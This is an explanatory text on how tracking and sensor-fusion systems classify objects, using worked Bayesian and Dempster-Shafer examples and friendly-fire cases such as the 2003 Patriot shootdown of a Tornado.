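Current systems still treat views as independent. The *Matisse* paper (2026) acknowledges that nearly identical views may inflate the confidence of its method, which chooses camera positions for building three-dimensional models. The method favours new viewpoints to limit the problem but does not model the correlations between views.

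### Letting motion inform the class

Joint tracking and classification estimates an object's movement and its class together. The tracker uses a separate motion model for each class to predict the object's next position. It then raises the probability of the classes whose models predicted the actual position better.

Suppose the models describe how far an object moves sideways in half a second, using normal distributions centred on zero. Bicycles mostly follow their lane, so their standard deviation is 0.3 metres. Pedestrians may stand still or walk in either direction, so theirs is 0.9 metres. The probability density of a sideways movement x is:

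P(x | class) = exp(−x² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

A movement of 0.6 metres has about twice the probability density under "pedestrian" as under "bicycle", and a movement of 1.2 metres has about 400 times the density. If the object stays in its lane, the evidence favours "bicycle" 3 to 1, because the pedestrian model spreads its probability over many other movements.

Likelihood ratios this large depend heavily on the assumed standard deviations. If bicycles really have a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, the ratio for a 1.2-metre movement drops from 400 to 2. This matters because *CANMOT* (2026) finds that widely used driving trackers severely underestimate the uncertainty of their position estimates. The trackers it tested use the Kalman filter, which combines predicted and measured positions according to the uncertainty of each. Setting the uncertainty separately for each class made tracking more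 accurate and the error estimates more realistic, though still not fully consistent with the actual errors.

In this scheme, class helps predict motion and motion helps identify class, so an early mistake can reinforce itself if the tracker commits to one class. *DINO-CoDT* (2025), for example, assumes constant velocity for vehicles and trucks but allows pedestrians and bicycles to turn and accelerate. A pedestrian mislabelled as a vehicle would get the wrong motion model, and the poor predictions could cause the tracker to lose the person. Running the models in parallel avoids this but takes more computing.

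If the software in Uber's car had kept the object's earlier positions, its steady sideways movement would have counted against it being a vehicle or bicycle following the left lane. Motion is less useful when two classes can move alike, as when a hostile aircraft flies an airliner's usual route at an airliner's speed. Radar tracking then provides little evidence for either class. Testing a final label against physical limits is a separate check.

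### Multiple hypothesis tracking

All these updates assume the tracker has linked each detection to the right object. When a pedestrian walks past a parked bicycle, the next detection could belong to either, and a wrong choice mixes their histories.

A tracker can resolve uncertainty about which detection belongs to which object as soon as it arises. *Target Tracking Le 4* (Hendeby and Karlsson, 2019) describes one method that picks the single best assignment of detections to objects at every step, and another that blends the current possibilities into one estimate. Multiple hypothesis tracking instead keeps several assignments and uses later data to choose between them. Donald Reid, then an engineer at Lockheed, published it in 1979. In an interview about the method's origins (Chong and Reid, 2024), Reid recalls describing it to a colleague as a way to delay assignment decisions, and admits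 he wrote only enough code to produce the paper's figures.

The hypotheses in the method's name are about which detection came from which object, so "branch" is a clearer word here. In one branch, the last detection might have come from the pedestrian, in another from the bicycle, and in a third it might have been a false alarm. Each branch has a probability and its own estimates of position and speed. When new detections arrive, every branch splits into new branches, one for each way of explaining them.

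The number of branches grows very quickly. With one track and one detection per frame, each branch splits into at least three, because the detection may come from the tracked object, a new object or nothing real. After ten frames there are at least 3¹⁰ = 59,049 branches, or at least 236,196 if each has a separate version for each of four classes. Two tracks and two detections allow 14 combinations in a single frame.

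Trackers therefore merge branches that have become nearly identical and delete, or prune, improbable ones (Leibe, *Computer Vision II*, 2014). Popp, Pattipati and Bar-Shalom, in *m-best S-D assignment algorithm with application to multitarget tracking*, give a way to find approximately the best few assignments without listing all the others. These shortcuts make the method practical, and *Forty Years of Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (2019) reviews its use in surveillance and other fields. But a pruned tracker may miss the optimal solution, because finding it requires considering every feasible assignment in some way (Brekke and Chitre, 2018).

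### How pruning deletes the truth

The true branch can look improbable for a while, especially at long range. Suppose a tracker deletes any branch that is less than 2% as probable as the best one. The object on the dark road is a pedestrian, but four blurred frames each favour a vehicle 2 to 1, and then two clear frames each favour a pedestrian 10 to 1:

| Frame | Pedestrian-to-vehicle odds without pruning | With pruning at 0.02 |
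|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Blurred 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Blurred 2 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Blurred 3 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Blurred 4 | 0.014 | Deleted |
| Clear 1 | 0.14 | – |
| Clear 2 | 1.4 | – |

"Pedestrian" would lead after two clear frames if it had not been pruned. Because it was, "vehicle" is the only hypothesis left, and the clear frames cannot change that. The pruning depends on treating the four blurred frames as independent. If they all carried the same evidence, the odds for "pedestrian" should have stayed at 0.11, well above the pruning threshold.

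A tracker can also lose a class hypothesis when it merges branches. Two branches may agree on an object's position and speed but differ on its class, with probabilities of 0.50 for "vehicle" and 0.10 for "pedestrian". A tracker that merges them and keeps only the likelier label discards the pedestrian hypothesis. If it keeps both class probabilities instead, the merged branch has a total probability of 0.60, of which a sixth belongs to "pedestrian".

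Since memory limits the number of branches, a tracker needs a rule for which improbable ones to keep. It can always keep the best branch for each class that would be dangerous to miss, such as a pedestrian for a car or a friendly aircraft for an air defence battery. This adds only a few branches per object. The tracker can also wait for a different view before deleting any branch, so that repeated observations from one bad angle cannot eliminate a class. If none of the surviving branches fits the data, it can start a new track, but a new track has no earlier positions, so it needs at least one more observation before it can show that a pedestrian is crossing.

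## Combining sensors and identifying aircraft

A tracker combines observations of one object over time. Most cars and air defence systems also use sensor fusion, which combines evidence from several sensors into one estimate. The choice of rule for weighing this evidence matters most when the sensors disagree.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule handles several sensors by multiplication. Each sensor contributes one likelihood ratio, and the base rates enter only once:

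P(A | E₁, …, Eₙ) / P(B | E₁, …, Eₙ) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | B) × … × P(Eₙ | A) / P(Eₙ | B)

On the country road with one pedestrian for every twenty vehicles, the narrow radar echo had a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of a pedestrian, which gave odds of 1 to 2. If a thermal camera also picks up the kind of warm, upright shape that 40% of pedestrians but only 5% of vehicles produce, the likelihood ratio for that shape is 8. The odds become 1/20 × 10 × 8 = 4, and the probability of a pedestrian is 80%.

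The multiplication requires conditional independence, the condition that successive frames from one camera usually violate. For two sensors it means:

P(E₁, E₂ | class) = P(E₁ | class) × P(E₂ | class)

Different sensors meet this condition more often than successive frames do, but not always. Suppose the "vehicle" class includes motorcycles, and most vehicles that return a narrow echo or show a warm, upright shape are motorcycles with riders. The two signals then tend to appear together. Multiplying their separate rates gives 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.3% of vehicles producing both, but the true share might be 4%. If the signals are independent for pedestrians, 0.60 × 0.40 = 24% of them produce both. The combined likelihood ratio is then 24 / 4 = 6 instead of 80, and the probability of a pedestrian is 23% instead of 80%.

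### Dempster-Shafer theory

Bayesian fusion needs a base rate for every class, but these rates are sometimes unknown. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976, lets a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. Each source divides a total belief mass of 1 among sets of classes. Mass on "pedestrian or bicycle" supports the pair without favouring either, and mass on the set of all classes means "unknown".

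Suppose the radar and the thermal camera assign these masses:

| Set of classes | Radar | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0 | 0.50 |
| Vehicle | 0 | 0.20 |
| Pedestrian or bicycle | 0.60 | 0 |
| Any class (unknown) | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Dempster's rule multiplies every radar mass by every camera mass and gives each product to the classes that the two sets share. If the sets share no class, the product counts as conflict. The rule throws the conflict away and scales up the rest:

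m(S) = [sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs whose shared classes are S] / (1 − K)

Here K is the total conflict. The radar's "pedestrian or bicycle" and the camera's "vehicle" share no class, so K = 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The products supporting "pedestrian" are 0.60 × 0.50 and 0.40 × 0.50. They add up to 0.50, and dividing by 1 − K = 0.88 gives 0.57. The other results are 0.20 for "pedestrian or bicycle", 0.09 for "vehicle" and 0.14 for "unknown".

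The result is a range for each class. At least 0.57 of the mass supports a pedestrian, and up to 0.91 is compatible with one. For a vehicle the range is 0.09 to 0.23. A wide range means that much of the sensor evidence neither supports the class nor rules it out, which a single probability would not show.

Dempster-Shafer theory also requires independent sources, because Dempster's rule multiplies the belief masses they assign. The theory doesn't require base rates, but when the system's designers know that a class is very rare, starting from "unknown" leaves out useful information unless they add the base rate as another source.

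### When sensors contradict each other

In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist known for fuzzy logic, published an example in which Dempster's rule gives a strange answer. Put in terms of air defence, a radar assigns 0.99 to "missile" and 0.01 to "balloon", while an infrared camera assigns 0.99 to "airliner" and 0.01 to "balloon". The four products are:

| | Camera: airliner, 0.99 | Camera: balloon, 0.01 |
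|---|---|---|
| **Radar: missile, 0.99** | 0.9801 (conflict) | 0.0099 (conflict) |
| **Radar: balloon, 0.01** | 0.0099 (conflict) | 0.0001 (balloon) |

The conflict is 0.9999. The rule discards it and divides the remaining 0.0001 by 0.0001, so "balloon" gets a mass of 1, meaning certainty, even though both sensors gave it a very low mass.

Defenders of the rule reply that this result follows from the inputs. The radar assigned zero mass to "airliner" and the camera assigned zero to "missile", which rules both out. If both sensors are right, only a balloon remains. Bayesian multiplication gives the same answer from likelihoods with the same zeros, so the example doesn't favor Bayes. But no real sensor can justify those zeros, and an operator who sees only "balloon, 1.00" cannot tell that almost all the evidence was in conflict.

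One repair is to discount each source by its reliability. If each sensor is 90% reliable, the system multiplies its masses by 0.9 and moves the other 0.1 to "unknown". Other repairs change the rule. Yager's rule moves all the conflict to "unknown", and proportional conflict redistribution returns each conflicting product to the classes that produced it, in proportion to their masses. Zadeh's example then comes out like this:

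| Method | Missile | Balloon | Airliner | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dempster's rule, sensors 90% reliable | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Yager's rule | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | 0.4999 | 0 |

Discounting seems the most sensible of these methods because its one extra number is how often the sensor is right, which engineers can test. That number still needs care, since a sensor that is 99% reliable in clear air may be much less reliable in rain. None of the methods can show which sensor is wrong. When two sensors conflict almost totally, both may even be right, because the tracker has linked a missile on the radar with an airliner on the camera. A system should therefore report K along with the combined result, whatever rule it uses.

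### Evidence about an aircraft

Air defence crews often have to identify objects they cannot see. They can use the object's flight profile (speed, altitude, heading and rate of descent), its radar signature (the strength and structure of the echo) and its position relative to the air corridors set aside for friendly flights. They can also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists five IFF modes, including the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4.

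A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, since an enemy would need the code to produce one. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The aircraft's transponder may have failed, its crew may have set the wrong code, or the ground unit may lack the codes to send a challenge. Airliners do not answer Mode 4 challenges, so a missing reply in that mode cannot distinguish an airliner from an enemy aircraft.

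Suppose that a battery tracks one missile for every 1,000 friendly aircraft, and that the other numbers below come from tests. The last column multiplies the likelihood ratios as the evidence arrives:

| Evidence | Chance for a missile | Chance for a friendly aircraft | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 0.001 |
| No IFF reply | 1.00 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.02 |
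| Descent towards the battery | 0.90 | 0.06 | 15 | 0.30 |
| Small radar echo | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Position in a return corridor | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

Based on the missing reply alone, the probability of a missile is only 2%. If a third of friendly aircraft fail to answer, the likelihood ratio drops from 20 to 3 and the probability to 0.3%. Repeating the challenge adds little evidence, because a transponder that has failed will not answer later challenges either.

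Accounting for the return corridor lowers the probability of a missile from 55% to 11%, but 11% is still too high because it treats descent and position as independent. Friendly aircraft descend in the corridor because they are about to land. If half the friendly aircraft there are descending, the likelihood ratio for the descent is 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8 instead of 15, and the probability of a missile is 1.4%. A system that scored each item separately would overstate the threat from friendly aircraft coming in to land.

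### NATO's method

NATO's standard for combining such evidence, STANAG 4162, is Bayesian. Two public papers explain how it works: Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, who supported the standard's development and built a prototype for a German air control centre, and Bodenmüller, in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, who extends it to ships and ground targets at Airbus. The process has five steps:

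1. Each source makes a declaration about a track, such as "reply received" or "no reply".
2. A table prepared in advance gives the probability of that declaration for each kind of object the source can distinguish.
3. A second table converts these probabilities into common categories, such as own forces, enemy forces and non-aligned.
4. The system multiplies the results from all sources and then applies the "force mix ratio", which is the base rate of each category in the area.
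5. A loss table sets out how bad each wrong identification would be, and the system recommends the identity with the lowest expected loss.

The conversion in step 3 is a weighted average:

P(declaration | category) = Σ P(declaration | kind of object) × P(kind of object | category)

For IFF, objects could be divided into those with a working transponder and the right code, and everything else. Suppose 97% of friendly aircraft are of the first kind, which fails to answer 2% of challenges, and the second kind never answers. The probability of no reply is then 0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 1 ≈ 0.05 for a friendly aircraft and 1 for an enemy or neutral one. A missing reply is therefore moderate evidence that an aircraft is not friendly, but it doesn't help distinguish an enemy from a neutral.

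Bodenmüller treats a missing signal this way for AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity. "Not received" is a declaration with its own row of probabilities, because a ship may have no transponder or may have switched it off. Bodenmüller also gives received data less than full trust, since a ship can easily broadcast a false identity.

The method warns operators when evidence conflicts. Before multiplying, the system compares every pair of sources and flags cases where one rates a category very likely and the other rates it very unlikely, or where each strongly favours a different category. It later compares the combined evidence with the force mix ratio in the same way. In Zadeh's example, operators would learn that the radar and the camera conflict before they saw the classification "balloon".

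Stroscher and Schneider found that imprecise probabilities in the tables caused no problem as long as the sources were known and contributed something to the identification. They also report that live data differed from what the specifications suggested, so the tables need long field tests. NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), since replaced by a newer edition, has a chapter on fusion options for sources that are not conditionally independent.

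Bodenmüller also recommends that units exchange their likelihoods, not just final labels. A unit that receives only "hostile" cannot tell what evidence the label is based on, or whether it has already counted that evidence itself.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. The batteries fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, stopping eight and probably the ninth. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

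At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a British Tornado was descending through about 18,000 feet towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF challenge, got no answer and fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, Patriot's computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado met them as it started its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

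The crew's unanswered challenge was hardly a separate check on the label, because a missing reply was already one of the criteria and both depended on the same transponder. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The inquiry considered the most likely cause to be a power failure, which the cockpit might not have displayed. There was a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but the airmen could use it only if they knew about the failure.

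Mode 1 could have provided a second way to identify the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery was operating alone while its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this might have made the codes harder to obtain, and that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The Cove, an Australian Army journal, adds that the Tornado was flying in a pair and that the other aircraft's IFF worked.

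The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing, but they were trained to fire early and trust the system. The Tornado's route home was also planned without considering where the Patriot batteries were. After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command called for an IFF challenge to every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

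American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the US finding that a transponder failure led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft. The British inquiry treated the failure as one of several contributing factors.

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, doubted even that the transponder had failed. In The Register's *Patriot missile*, he infers from the British summary that the battery's data recorder was not running. If so, nobody can confirm that the crew challenged the Tornado properly. He also asks how a subsonic aircraft could be mistaken for a missile that flies at about twice the speed of sound. Broad criteria partly explain this, but the British summary does not give the speeds they allowed.

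### Two batteries with the same error

On April 2, 2003, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. The official summary says the matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

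Two reports that share a cause are little better as evidence than one, as with similar frames from one camera. These batteries used the same kind of radar and looked at the same aircraft, and the command centre relied on what the first battery had told it, so the agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

The summary does not explain why the crews mistook a jet for a faster missile. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Postol hypothesizes that batteries close together picked up one another's radar signals, which created false targets that the system then matched with real aircraft. Neither Raytheon, which makes Patriot, nor the Army confirmed this. If he is right, the errors had a shared cause, so their probabilities cannot be multiplied as if they were independent.

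The Defense Science Board found weaknesses that went beyond the two crews. Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Links between Patriot, radar aircraft and warships were so limited that a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. The Board called for fixing Mode 4, establishing safe return corridors, sharing information better and giving operators more control.

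### One missile for every 4,000 flights

The Board compared the nine missile engagements with about 41,000 coalition flights over 30 days, and described this as a ratio of 4,000 friendly objects to each enemy one. As a rough base rate, it shows how hard the task was. Suppose a test catches 99% of missiles and wrongly flags 1% of friendly aircraft:

| | Number | Flagged as missiles |
|---|---|---|
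| Missiles | 1 | 0.99 |
| Friendly aircraft | 4,000 | 40 |
| All | 4,001 | 40.99 |

Only 0.99 / 40.99 = 2.4% of the flagged objects are missiles. In odds form, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4,000 by the likelihood ratio of 99 gives about 1 to 40. Catching every missile would barely change this, because it would not reduce the number of aircraft flagged by mistake. For a flagged object to be equally likely to be a missile or an aircraft, the test could flag only about one aircraft in 4,000.

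At the moment of firing, Patriot did far better than this imaginary test. By the Board's count, it fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 82% of its targets were real missiles. Those figures exclude wrong labels that did not lead to a launch. Robert Riggs, a television reporter with a Patriot unit, described screens that showed friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles, an error the system sometimes corrected.

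The ratio has other limits as a base rate. It is based on flights, but a battery classifies tracks. Several batteries may track one flight many times, while another flight never comes within range. The Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. The nine enemy objects were all ballistic missiles, whereas the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The Board's summary records no attack by an anti-radiation missile, so the ratio for that label may have been even more lopsided.

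The odds can also change faster than a 30-day average shows. If a report of enemy launches raises the base rate to one missile for every 100 aircraft, about half of the same test's missile warnings are correct. Crews are then right to take a warning more seriously, but friendly aircraft may be flying home through the same airspace.

Several recent shootdowns happened under such conditions. On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, as Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) recounts. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the errors to many problems, some of them systemic.

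In March 2026, during Iranian air attacks, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es, whose six crew members survived. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. US Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributes the shootdown to "Kuwaiti air defenses", but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected.

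On December 4, 2026, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command calls "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The investigation is still open. These public accounts of the two 2026 incidents do not establish whether software mislabelled the aircraft or a person misjudged them.

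### The drone at Tower 22

A low base rate of attacks can also lead a crew to dismiss a real one. On January 28, 2024, a drone hit the sleeping quarters at Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The explanation for why nobody stopped it changed twice.

A day later, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) quoted two unnamed officials who said the base may have confused the drone with an American one returning at the same time. But in February, The Intercept (2024) reported that a preliminary investigation had concluded that the base never detected the drone, and The Spokesman-Review cited officials who believed it had flown too low for radar.

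The Army's full investigation supports neither explanation as first given. According to The Washington Post (2025), which obtained a redacted copy of the report, an unknown object did appear on the radar screen about four minutes before the explosion. The investigation blamed the operations centre for a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". Crew members said they had not seen a drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter.

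The friendly drone contributed by distracting the crew. The crew and a powerful surveillance camera were tracking it as it came in to land when the unknown object appeared. Because the crew could see the friendly drone, they had good reason to treat the unknown object as something else. The attackers may have timed the strike for that moment.

The crew also had reason to think an attack was more likely than the base rate suggested. About 90 minutes earlier, the base had received a report that militias were discussing an attack on US forces in the area, and the second-in-command had told the watch team to stay vigilant. Even a modest probability of an attack could have justified an order to take cover, but nobody gave one. The investigation found that the night crew was exhausted, unsure of its roles and reluctant to make important decisions.

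The radars did not identify whether an object was a drone, so the crew had to label objects themselves. An airman who had served at the base in 2023 told The Intercept that one radar was broken 80% of the time. Four months before the attack, the Army's regional command had refused the base a radar that was better at detecting drones. It had also refused a system that could shoot them down, because the only one available was being used for training in the United States.

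## Checking a label against physics and motion

Postol's doubt about the Tornado's "missile" label suggests a simple plausibility check, which compares the speed a label implies with the speed on the radar track. At 18,000 feet, sound travels at about 320 metres per second, so a missile at twice the speed of sound covers 6.4 kilometres in ten seconds, and a subsonic aircraft covers less than half that distance. A radar can easily measure the difference. But the check works only if the label implies a narrow range of speeds, and Patriot's criteria may have been too broad for that.

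### From a label to an expected observation

Checks of this kind follow four steps:

1. Take the proposed label, with the position, size, speed and heading that the system has estimated.
2. Work out what the sensors should record if the label is true, allowing for measurement error.
3. Compare this with what they did record.
4. Raise the probability of the label if the two agree, and lower it if they don't.

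If a classifier already relies heavily on an object's size, a second test of size adds little. The table gives examples for a road, with ordinary reasons why a correct label might fail:

| Property | Expectation if the label is true | Why a true label can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A car is more than 3 metres long | A wall hides most of the car |
| Speed | A pedestrian moves at less than about 12 m/s | The tracker has joined two people into one track |
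| Acceleration | A car brakes at no more than about 1 g | The position estimate jumps between frames |
| Ground contact | A car's wheels touch the road | The car is on a transporter |
| Visible parts | A pedestrian has a head and legs | A parked van hides the legs |
| Agreement between sensors | Lidar finds a surface where the camera places the object | The two sensors recorded at slightly different times |

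Several of these tests can give wrong results for partly hidden objects. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) treats anything under 2 metres in length and width as a pedestrian or cyclist, with a plausible speed below 20 metres per second. If a barrier hides most of a car on a motorway, the visible part may measure 1.5 metres and move at 30 metres per second. The car then looks like an impossibly fast cyclist, although its measured position and speed are correct.

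Lidar can test whether a reported object exists. *TruPercept* (2019), a design for cars that share their detections, checks the laser returns around the object. If some come from behind it and none from in front of it or inside it, the beams have passed through the space it should fill, so the object is almost certainly absent. Getting no returns from that direction would be weaker evidence of absence, because some dark surfaces reflect too little light to register.

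In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) compare a camera's list of objects with a lidar's, but only inside a zone around the car whose size and shape depend on the car's speed and steering. They require at least two sensors to consistently detect every object in that zone. They tested the method on a model car in a laboratory, where conditions differ greatly from those in traffic. Agreement about position confirms only that something is there, and the two sensors' classifiers may still give it the same wrong label.

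### Limits on motion

An object's track provides evidence that a single frame cannot. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, combine a motion test with a lidar test. The motion test treats an object as implausible if any of these holds after an allowance for measurement error:

- its turn rate exceeds a set maximum
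- it speeds up or slows down by more than 7 m/s²
- its new position is too far from the position that its previous speed and heading predicted.

Suppose the system measures an object's speed as 2 m/s and, a tenth of a second later, as 5 m/s. The implied acceleration is 30 m/s². If each speed has an error of 1 m/s, the error in the acceleration is √(1² + 1²) / 0.1 ≈ 14 m/s². Subtracting that error leaves 16 m/s², still far over the limit of 7 m/s². At this interval, the rule flags jumps in speed above 7 × 0.1 + 1.4 = 2.1 m/s, and in simulation the monitor did catch most brief speed errors above about 2 m/s.

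A steady speed error is harder to catch. If the system reports a standing pedestrian as moving at 5 m/s in every frame, the acceleration is zero, so only the position test can expose the mistake. With updates every twentieth of a second, the predicted position is off by just 25 centimetres each time, which is within the allowance for error. The monitor reliably caught steady speed errors only above 6 m/s. Buerkle and colleagues give 3 m/s as a typical error that matters for safety, since it is roughly the difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian. The monitor can therefore miss dangerous errors between 3 and 6 m/s. Comparing positions a second apart would reveal a 5-metre discrepancy, but the warning would come later.

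The lidar test checks that each reported object overlaps a cell that the lidar shows as occupied. With half-metre cells, it caught lasting position errors of 0.7 metres or more, which the motion test cannot detect. An occupied cell that no reported object covers also suggests that the detector has missed something. In real lidar recordings, the share of position errors the test caught levelled off at about 90% because the laser could not reach some objects. Both tests together took about 30 milliseconds on a low-power processor.

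These limits are the same for every object, so the monitor checks positions and speeds more than classes. To test a label, engineers would need separate limits for each class, because a sideways step that is normal for a pedestrian is impossible for a bus.

### Predicting the radar echoes of a car

*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) derives the expected observation in much more detail. A neural network takes the echoes from one radar cycle and outputs a box with a position, length, width and heading. The check calculates which echoes a car in that box should produce.

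The check first uses the heading to work out which sides of the car face the radar. It then divides the edges of the box into cells 10 centimetres wide and estimates the strength of the echo from each, which depends on the angle of the surface and falls with the fourth power of distance. Finally, it estimates how many separate detections each cell should give. Wheels give extra detections because the radar separates echoes by speed, and parts of a rolling tyre move at anything from zero to twice the car's speed.

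To compare the expected echoes with the measured ones, the check uses the Wasserstein distance. This is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into another, counting both how much has to move and how far. Along a row of cells of width w, it is:

W = w × Σᵢ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the running totals of the two distributions up to cell i. Suppose three cells should contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the detections, but actually contain 20%, 30% and 50%. The expected running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and the actual ones are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, so W = 10 cm × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0) = 6 cm. This is equivalent to moving 30% of the detections by 20 centimetres. A cell-by-cell comparison would give the same result whether those detections were 20 centimetres or 2 metres out of place.

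The check repeats the whole calculation for 21 rotations of the box, from −10° to +10°. For each rotation θ it adds three distances, covering the position, number and strength of the echoes:

S(θ) = W_position(θ) + W_number(θ) + W_strength(θ)

Each distance is scaled from 0 for the best of the 21 rotations to 1 for the worst. The check then applies the rotation with the lowest total. In one frame, the network's own heading had a total of about 1.7, and the check turned the box by 6°, where the total was lowest.

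Engert and colleagues tested this on 1,192 real radar frames that they had not used to develop the model:

| | Network alone | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean heading error | 3.50° | 2.84° |
| Root-mean-square error | 5.28° | 4.29° |
| Frames with an error under 2° | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Frames with an error of 5° or more | 23.7% | 15.9% |

Both averages fell by about 19%. The reduction in large errors probably matters most, because a 5° heading error shifts a predicted path sideways by 1.7 metres over 20 metres of travel.

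The experiment tests heading rather than class. Because the check rescales each distance within the frame, one rotation always comes out best, even if the box contains a fence. Softmax has the same weakness. The unscaled distances might show that no rotation fits, and a system could also compare the echoes expected from a car with those expected from a van or a motorcycle, but Engert and colleagues tried neither approach.

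The check can also make a correct heading wrong. When the team gave it the true headings of 7,324 frames, it still rotated the boxes by an average of 3.35°. The published method always applies the best-scoring rotation. Rotating the box only when another rotation fits much better might avoid some of these errors.

The evidence is also narrow, because all 1,192 frames show one test car, indoors, within 25 metres of a stationary radar. At about 120 frames per run, they cover roughly ten passes, and successive frames within a pass are far from independent. The team's significance test, which gives a p-value below one in a quadrillion for the improvement, treats every frame as independent.

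### Shape and body parts

Two older designs come closer to testing the class. *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner, 2022) checks objects that a camera-based detector has labelled "car". It calculates four "energies" (unrelated to the energy test for unfamiliar objects), which are zero for a perfect fit and grow as the fit gets worse. They measure how well a model car's outline matches the camera image, how well its surface matches the lidar points, how far the detector's box is from the ground, and whether the box is upright.

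The ground energy is the square of the height in metres. With the team's threshold of 0.5, a car floating 0.8 metres above the road scores 0.64 and fails, but one floating half a metre up scores 0.25 and passes this part of the check.

The shape test can expose a wrong label. In one example, the detector had labelled a truck as a car. The test fitted a model car to the lidar points as closely as possible, then forced its wheels onto the road, and the fit remained poor. However, the test also rejected some real cars because sensor noise and motion had distorted their lidar points. It took an average of 680 milliseconds per object on an ordinary processor, far too slow for a car that updates its view of its surroundings ten times a second, though a graphics processor could shorten this.

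In the 2023 paper *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues pass each detection to a second classifier that looks for parts of the object. For a person, it looks for a head, arms, a torso, legs and hands, and for a car, it looks for wheels, windows, headlights, doors and a number plate. It picks a class based on the parts it finds and raises an alarm if that class differs from the detector's. An engineer can then see which parts were missing.

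Without any adjustment to the new images, it flagged only 4% of the detector's false detections of people and 12% of its false detections of cars. These figures are probably too low, because when the team inspected more than 50 of the supposed false detections that it had not flagged, most were real objects that the dataset's human labellers had omitted or marked inaccurately.

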